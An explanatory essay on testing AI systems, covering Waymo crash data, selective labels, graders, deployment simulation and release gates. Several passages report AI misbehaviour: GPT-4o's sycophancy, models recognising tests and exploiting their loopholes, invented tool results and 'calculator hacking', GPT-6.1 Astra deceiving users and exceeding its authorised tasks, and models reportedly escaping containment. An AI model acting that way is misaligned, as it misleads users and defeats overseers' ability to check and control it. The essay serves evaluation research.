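Driving evidence has since reached that scale. Waymo, the largest source of public data on driverless cars, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with the 58 expected for human drivers. If the human rate is correct and chance is the only source of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

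Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to judge fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. It puts its pace at over 4 million miles a week. Its total was within a week's driving of 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a record without deaths. At the same pace, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

Waymo also pools the miles driven by successive software versions. If it replaced the software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles, and a month without a death would be compatible with a death rate 16 times that of human drivers. Applying the pooled record to next month's version assumes that updates don't introduce new dangers.

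Researchers outside Waymo also found that its driverless cars crash less often than human drivers overall. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's rate was 35% lower in San Francisco but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues warn against comparing companies by crash counts, both because mileage data is missing and because companies drive on different roads and in different conditions.

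Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where its cars had driven few miles, so a good average on city streets was not evidence of how they would handle closed freeway lanes. In November 2026 California barred the cars from its freeways because three had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Waymo then recalled its fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries.

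### Getting more from fewer cases

Testers have several ways to avoid waiting for failures, and each replaces test cases with an assumption.

One way to reduce the number of test cases is to concentrate on dangerous situations. Suppose 1% of the hospital's patients have a condition that could cause the model to fail. If the model makes no errors on 3,000 of these patients, its failure rate in this group is at most 1 in 1,000, which adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the overall rate. The hospital has then met its target with a hundredth of the cases, but only if the model never fails on the other 99% of patients, which the test did not check.

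Waymo re-created fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests the cars can avoid many deadly human errors, if the simulator is realistic. Tests based on human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only the software makes.

Importance sampling turns such a test into an estimate of the overall rate. The tester picks dangerous cases more often than they occur and gives each failure the weight

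share of such cases in use / share of such cases in the test.

Suppose a dangerous kind of case makes up 1 in 1,000 cases in use but half of a 10,000-case test. Each failure on such a case gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. If the model fails on 20 of them, the estimated rate of these failures in use is 20 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 4 in a million cases. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million cases to find as many failures.

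The tester has to know how common the dangerous cases are. If they were really 1 in 100, the estimated failure rate would be ten times as high. The ordinary cases matter even more. A single failure among the 5,000 ordinary cases would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate fiftyfold. If none fail, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 6 in 10,000 on their failure rate, which is 150 times the estimate.

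Near misses are more common than accidents, so testers can count near misses and extrapolate. (The next section covers a version of this for chat models.) The method assumes that mild and severe events have the same causes and occur in a stable ratio. Waymo's data show how far off this can be. Its benchmarks imply that human drivers have about 57 serious crashes per 1,000 crashes with any injury. At that rate, Waymo's 183 or so injury crashes would include about ten serious ones, but Waymo counted three. Missing police reports might explain part of the difference. The extrapolation overestimated serious crashes here, but it would underestimate them for a system that rarely makes mistakes but makes severe ones.

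Structural arguments rely on how a system is built. If a model misses 1 emergency in 1,000 and an independent backup also misses 1 in 1,000, both will miss 1 in a million. Testing each on about 3,000 emergencies without a miss would support those two limits, whereas testing the pair directly would take 3 million. But if the backup fails on a tenth of the emergencies that the model misses, the joint rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence at the reliability levels aircraft need. Independence is also doubtful for learned models, since Lockfisch and colleagues found chest X-rays that all of their networks got wrong.

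A simpler backup is a fixed rule, such as sending a nurse to anyone whose oxygen level falls below 85%, whatever the model's output. Programmers can verify this rule as they would ordinary software. Such a backup protects only against dangers that someone thought to write a rule for, and in this example only if the oxygen sensor works.

Repairing a known fault doesn't show that the fault is gone until someone tests the repair. Waymo finished installing a repair in November 2025 after its cars had passed stopped school buses. A year later, the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the repair.

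### Outcomes that nobody recorded

All these methods assume that the tester can find out what happened in each case, but an earlier decision has often made that impossible. For example, a bank knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. This is called the selective labels problem.

Suppose a bank approved 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 5% of them defaulted. A new model would also approve 6,000, including 5,000 whom the bank approved and 1,000 whom it refused. Only 3% of those 5,000 defaulted, so the model looks like an improvement. But if 30% of the other 1,000 would default, the overall rate is (150 + 300) / 6,000 = 7.5%, which is worse than under the old policy. The bank can't tell from its records which policy is better because they don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, and even ten times as many records of the same kind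 would not supply that information.

The bank could lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, accepting some losses. It could also compare lenient and strict loan officers, which works if both see similar applicants. The hospital's data have the same gap whenever doctors test only the patients they suspect of being ill.

### Alarms that prevent what they predict

Even complete records can mislead once people act on a model, because its predictions can change the outcomes being recorded. Researchers call this performative prediction. A hospital alarm, for example, is meant to change what happens to the patient.

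The hospital's model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 350 would fall ill under the ward's usual care. Suppose nurses respond to the flags and prevent some of these illnesses:

| | No response | Nurses prevent 40% | Nurses prevent 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and fell ill | 350 | 210 | 35 |
| Not flagged and fell ill | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Measured precision | 35% | 21% | 3.5% |
| Measured recall | 70% | 58% | 19% |
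| All illnesses | 500 | 360 | 185 |

The more illness the nurses prevent, the worse the model looks. If they prevented about 95% of cases among flagged patients, those patients would fall ill no more often than the rest, and an analyst might conclude that the flags were meaningless. Retraining on these records would be worse, because the new model would assign such patients a low risk and stop flagging them, and they would start falling ill again.

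Acting on a forecast can also make it look better. Some sepsis labels depend on whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alarm prompts those orders, more flagged patients will get the label, and the model's measured precision will rise even though it predicts no better.

To separate prediction from effect, the hospital could hide a random half of the flags. With a 40% reduction, about 175 of the 500 patients with hidden flags would fall ill and about 105 of the 500 with visible ones. The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8.5 to 19.5. The patients with hidden flags show how well the model predicts, and the difference shows how much good the alarm does. Hiding useful alarms is hard to justify once doctors know they work, so a hospital might instead introduce the model ward by ward in random order. (Hiding every flag before release, in a shadow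 test, measures only the first of these quantities.)

### People and models together

A model with the same test score can prevent more or less illness depending on how staff respond to its alarms. Suppose nurses on their own notice 60% of the patients who will fall ill, and the model finds 70%. If their misses are independent and nurses act on either warning, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 88%. If the nurses stop looking for themselves and wait for flags, they catch 70%. If they also ignore half the flags, they catch 35%, compared with 60% without the model.

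The medical trial published by Bean and colleagues in 2026, which Raman and colleagues reanalysed, measured how accuracy changed when people used language models. The models alone named the condition correctly 95% of the time, but their users did so only 34% of the time. On what the patient should do, from self-care to going to hospital, the models alone were right 56% of the time and their users 44%. The users did no better than people without a language model. Accuracy fell by 61 points on one task and 12 on the other, so a developer cannot estimate accuracy in use by subtracting a standard amount from a test score.

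People's opinions of a model are poor evidence of its results. Raman and colleagues describe another 2026 study, by Abaluck and colleagues, in which health workers received advice from a language model on testing patients for conditions such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their tests and diagnoses and preferred the notes written with the model's help, but they did not get better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

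People can also improve on what software would do alone. Remote staff can give Waymo's cars information in unusual situations when the cars request it, and the company credits this arrangement with helping it to expand safely. Its crash record therefore measures the combined performance of the cars and the staff, and can't establish how the software would perform without help or how the staff would cope with ten times as many requests.

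### What a hundred times more data would settle

If the hospital and the bank could each obtain a million past cases from their present sources, some of their doubts would shrink and others would stay exactly as they were:

| Question | 10,000 cases | 1,000,000 cases | What else could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common is a failure that never appeared? | Up to 3 in 10,000 | Up to 3 in a million | Nothing else needed |
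| What is the model's recall? | Within 4 points | Within 0.4 points | Nothing else needed |
| Would refused applicants have repaid? | Unknown | Unknown | Lending to a random few |
| How much illness does the alarm prevent? | Unknown | Unknown | Showing flags at random |
| What do users do with a correct answer? | Unknown | Unknown | A trial with users |

Resolving some doubts requires different test cases rather than more of them. A developer could have collected real conversations and built a test that revealed about half of the 61 points lost in the medical trial. The other half appeared only when people used the model.

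## Predicting how language models will behave after release

The hospital's model gives each patient one number, and the hospital later learns whether that patient fell ill. A chat model writes whole paragraphs, and an agent (a language model that can use software tools) also edits files, runs programs and sends messages. Developers want to know before release how often such a model will go wrong, but users can type anything, and developers have no recorded right answers to compare the output with.

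### Grading without an answer key

When someone asks a chat model whether to quit their job, hundreds of replies would be acceptable. Testers therefore describe what makes a reply bad and count the replies that fit the description. People would take too long to read hundreds of thousands of replies, so testers often have another language model, called a grader, check them.

A grader's false positives matter most when the behaviour is rare, for the same reason that a medical test's precision drops when the illness is rare. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 encourage a user's delusion. The grader catches all ten but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others, so it flags about 110 in total. If the next version of the model doubles the true number to 20, the total rises only to about 120, and the developers may not notice.

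Testers can sometimes check an agent's behaviour without a grader by setting a trap. Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, suggests planting invented records in folders that the task doesn't cover, then asking the agent to summarise a contract in a neighbouring folder. A log of the agent's actions shows whether it opened the planted records. Each trap tests for only one kind of mistake.

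Developers now often publish scores on 40 or more benchmarks with a new model, but the scores are so closely related that each additional one provides less evidence than it seems to. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected the public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model largely determine all of its scores. Five benchmarks were enough to predict a model's other published scores with a median error of 3.9 points. Most of the scores were for mathematics, coding, tool use and knowledge, so they are of little use for predicting how a model will treat an upset user. Zeng and Papailiopoulos add that a benchmark with a predictable score can still be worth running, because it may show where a model fails.

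### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap is the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how it performs in use. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected. A coding test that checks only a program's output has such a loophole, because a model could pass by writing a program that prints the expected output without computing it. They also describe abilities as "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but have trouble recovering from basic errors in long tasks, so success on hard questions doesn't guarantee success on easier tasks.

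Surveys give a rough idea of how common this gap is. In June 2026, VentureBeat (2026), a technology news site, surveyed 157 companies with at least 100 employees. Half had released an agent that passed their own tests and then failed a customer. Kota reports that across several VentureBeat surveys, 42% to 52% of companies had a tested product later fail. The October figure was 42%, and about half of those failures reached customers.

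With 157 answers, a figure of 50% has a margin of error of about eight points, so the variation between surveys may be due to chance. The companies also chose to take part, and *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, an account of the June survey, advises readers to treat the results as directional. The surveys count companies, not agents. If every agent that passed its tests had a 5% chance of failing later, a company with 14 agents would have a 51% chance of seeing at least one failure. The figures therefore show that such failures are common among the companies that answered, but not how likely a particular agent is to fail.

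Companies' willingness to rely on tests is also hard to judge from these surveys. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that about two thirds of companies in June, 75% in July and 56% in August allowed some changes to live systems on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. These swings may partly reflect who answered each time.

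### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chat service ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

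The new version generally did well on automated tests of ability and behaviour. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version, and the users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it.

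The warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none had been asked to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had only these impressions as grounds for holding back the update, and released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. Early use had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day.

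The trial with users was a weaker check than it appeared because it judged the updated model by the same kind of rating used to train it. In the update, OpenAI trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a change it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. A model that had learned to please people would do well in such a trial, just as a model that predicts cost does well when testers check it against cost. Adding more users would only have measured their approval more precisely.

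OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them precisely. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. The testers were right this time, but one case doesn't show how often such hunches are right. If testers find most updates slightly off, blocking all of them would also stop many harmless ones.

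### Replaying real conversations

A test for sycophancy helps only once someone has thought of sycophancy. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, present a method developed at OpenAI that starts from what users actually write:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
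2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the grader's instructions for each, and count. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

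Fixing the graders in step 4 prevents researchers from adjusting the measurement once they know the outcome. However, if a grader overcounts by the same amount before and after release, a forecast can look accurate even though both figures are wrong. A successful forecast is therefore evidence about the simulation but does not show that the grader is accurate.

Williams and colleagues applied the method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 behaviours they tracked, 11 involved harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others involved dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to this use of their data, so the results may not hold for those cases.

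The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 long after those models were released. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. These forecasts could not have been influenced by knowledge of the outcomes, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

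### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Among the nine kinds of harmful content that both methods could test, there were 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was right for 84% of changes of that size.

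Thirteen cases is a small number, and some of them are closely related. The simulation's lead comes from five cases, three of which concern extremist content in successive releases. None of the models had given extremist replies to the difficult prompts, so those prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, the scores are 20 of 27 for the simulation and 16 of 27 for the difficult prompts.

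The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves, which usually came within a factor of two to five of the real ones. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
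| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, suggesting that the behaviour would nearly disappear when it actually tripled.

Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates from three releases. This figure makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. In their published data for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, while assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87.

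They had registered a stricter comparison with that same assumption. If a behaviour appears in K of N replies and the forecast rate was p, the score is

−[ K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p) ] / N,

and lower is better. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average (p = 0.66), so it showed no significant advantage over reusing the last release's rates. This score gives common behaviours the most weight, and three of the 20 account for nearly all of the average difference. The simulation did much better on misstated tool results, and much worse on made-up facts and calculator hacking.

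The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Part of this pattern is automatic, because a forecast of no change is necessarily off by at least that factor in the first group and by less in the second. Developers also don't know in advance which behaviours will change.

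For six of nine kinds of content, the simulation did better than rates estimated from the difficult prompts (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can miss because the simulation differs from the real service, or because people's conversations have changed since the old model was in use. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own period of use, which gives three rates to compare:

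real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / rate on GPT-5.2's conversations).

The first ratio on the right is the environment error. Both of its rates come from the same model and period, so it mainly reflects the difference between the simulation and the real service. The second is the prefix error, named after the part of each conversation that the simulation keeps. The two errors can offset each other, as when one doubles the forecast and the other halves it.

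The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment accounted for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they say they have since fixed. If they're right, later forecasts should be noticeably better, but the GPT-5.4 results can't show that.

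Part of the prefix error may come from using old conversations. Within a single release, typical behaviour varied more from week to week than it did from one release to the next, though OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. The researchers think sampling only the latest conversations would help.

### New failures, tools and outsiders

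The audit in step 3 is meant to find problems that nobody has thought of. The only significant new problem that the researchers know of in these releases is calculator hacking, which arrived with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before release. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new. The researchers conclude that no new kind of misbehaviour occurs in more than about 3 replies per 100,000. This limit is higher than the roughly 0.4 per 100,000 that the rule of three would give, because they allow for up to ten new kinds and assume only that the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for that assumption is the audit's success with calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

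Simulated conversations are still unlikely to reveal much rarer failures. A million of them have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had one conversation a week, that failure would have occurred about 50 times a week.

Agents are harder to replay, because a candidate model can't be allowed to delete real files to see whether it would. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used its coding agent. They then used a third model to judge which of two endings to a session was real. At first it mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulating model had access to the original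 session, a copy of the code from that date, records of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. This result shows that one model could not reliably distinguish the simulations from real sessions, but it doesn't show that the simulations produce the right rates of misbehaviour.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of chats with much older models from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better.

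### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it can make test results too favourable. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of cases when it treats the situation as real, and in 0.4% when it recognises a test. Testers will measure a rate of 1.6%, fairly close to 2%, if the model recognises a quarter of the tests, but only about 0.42%, roughly a fifth of the real rate, if it recognises 99% of them.

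Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, asked directly, classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's written reasoning mentions that it is in a test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's written reasoning discusses how people are overseeing it ("metagaming") | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

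Alignment tests check for misbehaviour, such as scheming or cheating, rather than lack of ability. On all three measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. This is the paper's strongest result, and it makes sense because the model receives the same kind of text in both cases.

How serious the problem is for traditional tests is debatable, since these figures range from about 1% to nearly 100%. The highest figures measure whether a model can recognize a test when asked, but it might never consider that question while doing the task. The copy relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". The figures for written reasoning are closer to what happens during a test, but they exclude any recognition that the model doesn't write down. Williams and colleagues warn that future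 models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intentions, which would lower this measure even if awareness rose.

None of the three measures how much behaviour changes. A grader model judged that awareness of being tested influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations, but this judgement depends on how the grader interpreted the model's reasoning. A more direct method would compare results on the same tasks with and without the signs of a test. Bengio and colleagues' finding that models increasingly recognise tests also doesn't show how much their behaviour changes as a result.

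### GPT-6.1 Astra

If models mostly behave better when they know they are being tested, a bad test result is harder to dismiss than a good one. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of bad test results. The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, told The Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised tasks and at telling users accurately what it had done, according to a summary in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). The New York Times also reported that the model fell short of safety standards (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release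 over deceptive behavior*).

In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had said that it used tests for deception mostly to track progress, not to block releases. But by September 2026, it had an alignment test that a model must pass before even the company's own staff can use it, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. The pressure on the company had also grown. Kanchwala reports that two OpenAI models had escaped containment since July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for developers. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the decision to cancel was due to the new rules and how much to the pressure from these incidents.

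The cancellation also means that nobody will learn how often GPT-6.1 Astra would have exceeded its authority in real use, just as the bank has no records on the applicants it refused. Nobody can therefore check whether the tests overstated the danger. Replaying real work sessions with both Astra models would at least give an estimate of how much worse the cancelled model was.

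## From test results to a release decision

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor in tests. A developer can also set a fixed minimum, as the hospital did when it required at least 90% accuracy. Either way, the developer has to combine the results of many checks into one decision, and someone needs the authority to make it.

### A fixed limit or the current model

A model that meets a fixed limit may still be worse than the one it replaces, and a model that beats the current one may still be bad. Suppose the hospital's current model finds 350 of the 500 ill test patients and a new candidate finds 360. If the results came from two separate groups of patients, the difference of two percentage points would have a margin of error of nearly six. But both models scored the same patients, so only the patients on whom they disagree matter. Say the candidate finds 40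 patients whom the current model misses, and misses 30 whom it finds. The standard error of the difference is then

√( 40 + 30 − (40 − 30)² / 500 ) / 500 ≈ 1.7 percentage points,

and the 95% interval runs from 1.3 points worse to 5.3 points better. The hospital can't conclude that the candidate is better. If it had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to two points, perhaps because the candidate is cheaper to run, it could go ahead. But five replacements that each gave up almost two points would lose nearly ten between them, so the hospital needs a fixed minimum as well.

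### Pass, fail or inconclusive

RISED, the set of checks that Bellibatlu and colleagues designed for medical models, compares the whole 95% interval with the limit, and not just the measured value. The interval for the hospital's recall runs from 66% to 74%, which gives these verdicts:

| Required recall | Position of the interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Entirely above the limit | Pass |
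| 68% | On both sides of the limit | Inconclusive |
| 78% | Entirely below the limit | Fail |

With a requirement of 68%, a team that looked only at the measured recall of 70% would have passed the model. If a model's true recall exactly equals the requirement, this approach passes it about half the time, compared with 2.5% of the time under the interval rule.

If the hospital treated "inconclusive" as a pass, suppliers would have a reason to test on very few patients, because a small enough test almost never produces a clear failure. Withholding approval until the supplier has tested more patients is safer. With a measured recall of 70%, showing that the model meets a requirement of 68% would take about 2,000 ill patients, four times as many as the hospital has. The supplier should fix the number of patients in advance. If it checked the result after each of five equal batches and stopped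 at the first pass, a model exactly at the limit would pass about 7% of the time.

### Twenty checks at once

A sound model that goes through 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64), just as 20 comparisons between groups have a 64% chance of producing a spurious gap. A hospital that runs 20 such checks and rejects every model that fails any of them would therefore reject most sound models.

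Holm's correction, named after a Swedish statistician, limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, even if the checks are related:

1. For each of the m checks, calculate a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this bad if the model were sound in that respect.
2. Put the p-values in order, smallest first.
3. Compare the smallest with 0.05 / m, the next with 0.05 / (m − 1), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. Only the alarms before it count.

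If the three smallest of 20 p-values are 0.0004, 0.0026 and 0.004, their limits are 0.0025, 0.00263 and 0.00278. Only the first two alarms count, although all three would have counted without the correction.

The correction also makes real faults harder to detect. A check that would catch a certain fault 80% of the time on its own catches it only about 37% of the time when its p-value has to be below 0.0025. The correction therefore protects the developer from false alarms but makes it more likely that a fault will go undetected and harm patients.

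A release decision that requires a model to pass every check does not need the correction under the interval rule, because a model passes a check only if the data show that it is good enough. A model that falls short on one check could pass it only by luck, which happens at most 2.5% of the time however many other checks there are. However, requiring a pass on every check can block good models. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent checks has only a 12% chance of passing them all (0.9²⁰). Raising that to 80% requires about a 99% chance of passing each check, and therefore much larger tests.

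RISED combines the interval rule with Holm's correction for eight criteria, and its appendix shows how easy it is to lose track of what a small p-value means. The hypotheses it states all assume that the model is at fault, so a small p-value should count in the model's favour. Yet in an example with invented patients, the model fails the check on flipped decisions and passes the check on patients' ranking, although both p-values are below 0.001. The intervals don't have this ambiguity, so a hospital using RISED would do better to rely on them.

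### Gates and points

A gate is a check that a model must pass regardless of its other results. The alternative is to score each check and add up the scores, which lets a good result make up for a bad one.

Eniolade scored the five kidney-disease models whose AUC fell to about 0.5 on patients in Boston. Each of the eight criteria was worth two points for a pass and one for a near miss, so the maximum was 16. Four models scored 4 and one scored 2. Every model got two points because its code was public. Four got two more for giving a single definite answer for most patients, although Eniolade notes that for some of these models about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

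Those totals were too low to mislead anyone, but a useless model can score much higher. Suppose the hospital used this checklist on a program that gives every patient a risk of 5%. The program would fail on AUC but pass on calibration, both overall and within each group if the groups' rates are similar. It would classify every patient as healthy and be right for 95% of them, above the required 90%. These results would be the same at a similar hospital. If its code were published, the program would score 14 out of 16.

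Points are useful for weighing trade-offs. A gate rejects a model whether it misses a limit narrowly or by a wide margin, even though much better calibration may justify a slightly lower AUC. A team can use gates to exclude unacceptable models and then points to choose among the rest.

### RISED on 99,492 hospital stays

RISED has four gates, each with two criteria, and a model has to pass all four. Bellibatlu and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts whether people with diabetes will return to hospital. They had records of 99,492 stays and tested the model on a fifth of them. These were the main results:

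| Gate | Limit | Result | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions flipped by small changes to the inputs | Below 5% | 0.04% | 0.02% to 0.06% | Pass |
| Largest gap in AUC between groups | 0.05 | 0.262 | 0.110 to 0.346 | Fail |
| Decisions flipped by moving the threshold | 10% | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.8% | Fail |
| Time to score all test patients | 500 ms | 6.6 ms | None | Pass |

Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals are somewhat too narrow because some patients had several stays, but none of the pass-or-fail results is borderline. They conclude that the gates measure separate things, since a model can do extremely well on one and badly on another.

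The choice of a 50% risk threshold may explain both the best result and the worst. In the paper's example with invented patients, the model flagged anyone above that threshold. If the threshold was the same here, the model must have flagged hardly anyone, because its AUC was only 0.64 and, judging by its average error, about 11% of stays led to a readmission. Small changes to the inputs then flip almost no decisions, since almost nobody's predicted risk is near 50%. Moving the threshold to 10% flips about half of all decisions, since about half the patients have predicted risks between 10% and 50%. A hospital would probably set its threshold much nearer to 10%, where many patients' risks lie, so it would have to repeat the check on small input changes at that threshold before relying on the pass.

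A fifth part of RISED compares the scores with patients' medical need. The correlation was 0.15 when need was measured by the recorded outcome and 0.76 when it was measured by the number of earlier hospital stays, one of the model's own inputs. Bellibatlu and colleagues decided that a result so dependent on the choice of measure shouldn't block a release, but should prompt the hospital to find an independent measure of need.

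### Where the limits come from

Bellibatlu and colleagues say that the published sources behind their limits are informative but that the limits don't follow from them. They base the 5% limit on flipped decisions on a common tolerance for errors in medical prediction. The limit on the gap in AUC reflects the "spirit" of an FDA plan. For the 10% limit on threshold changes, they cite a discussion of how to choose thresholds. Nobody has yet checked whether models that pass do better in hospitals than models that fail. Users can change all the limits, and their choice can decide whether a model passes. In the example with invented patients, the model failed the first gate with a limit of 5% but would have passed with 7.5%.

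The results also suggest that the limit for threshold changes is set at the wrong level. Models failed this gate on eight of nine real data sets, including three on credit and income, and the result on the ninth was inconclusive. A gate that almost every model fails is little help in deciding which models to release.

A hospital can set better limits by starting from the consequences for patients. Each percentage point of recall lost means missing five more ill patients in every 10,000 admissions, and doctors can say how many extra misses they would accept in return for fewer false alarms. The hospital should write the limit down before anyone sees the results, because a limit chosen afterwards can always be set so that the model passes.

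### Building to the test

A fixed, public set of checks prevents developers from choosing whichever measures flatter their model. It is also cheap. Bellibatlu and colleagues say RISED takes under a minute per data set, while an expert review takes several days. (They count five common requirements that still need human judgement, such as justifying the sample size and choosing where to do external validation.)

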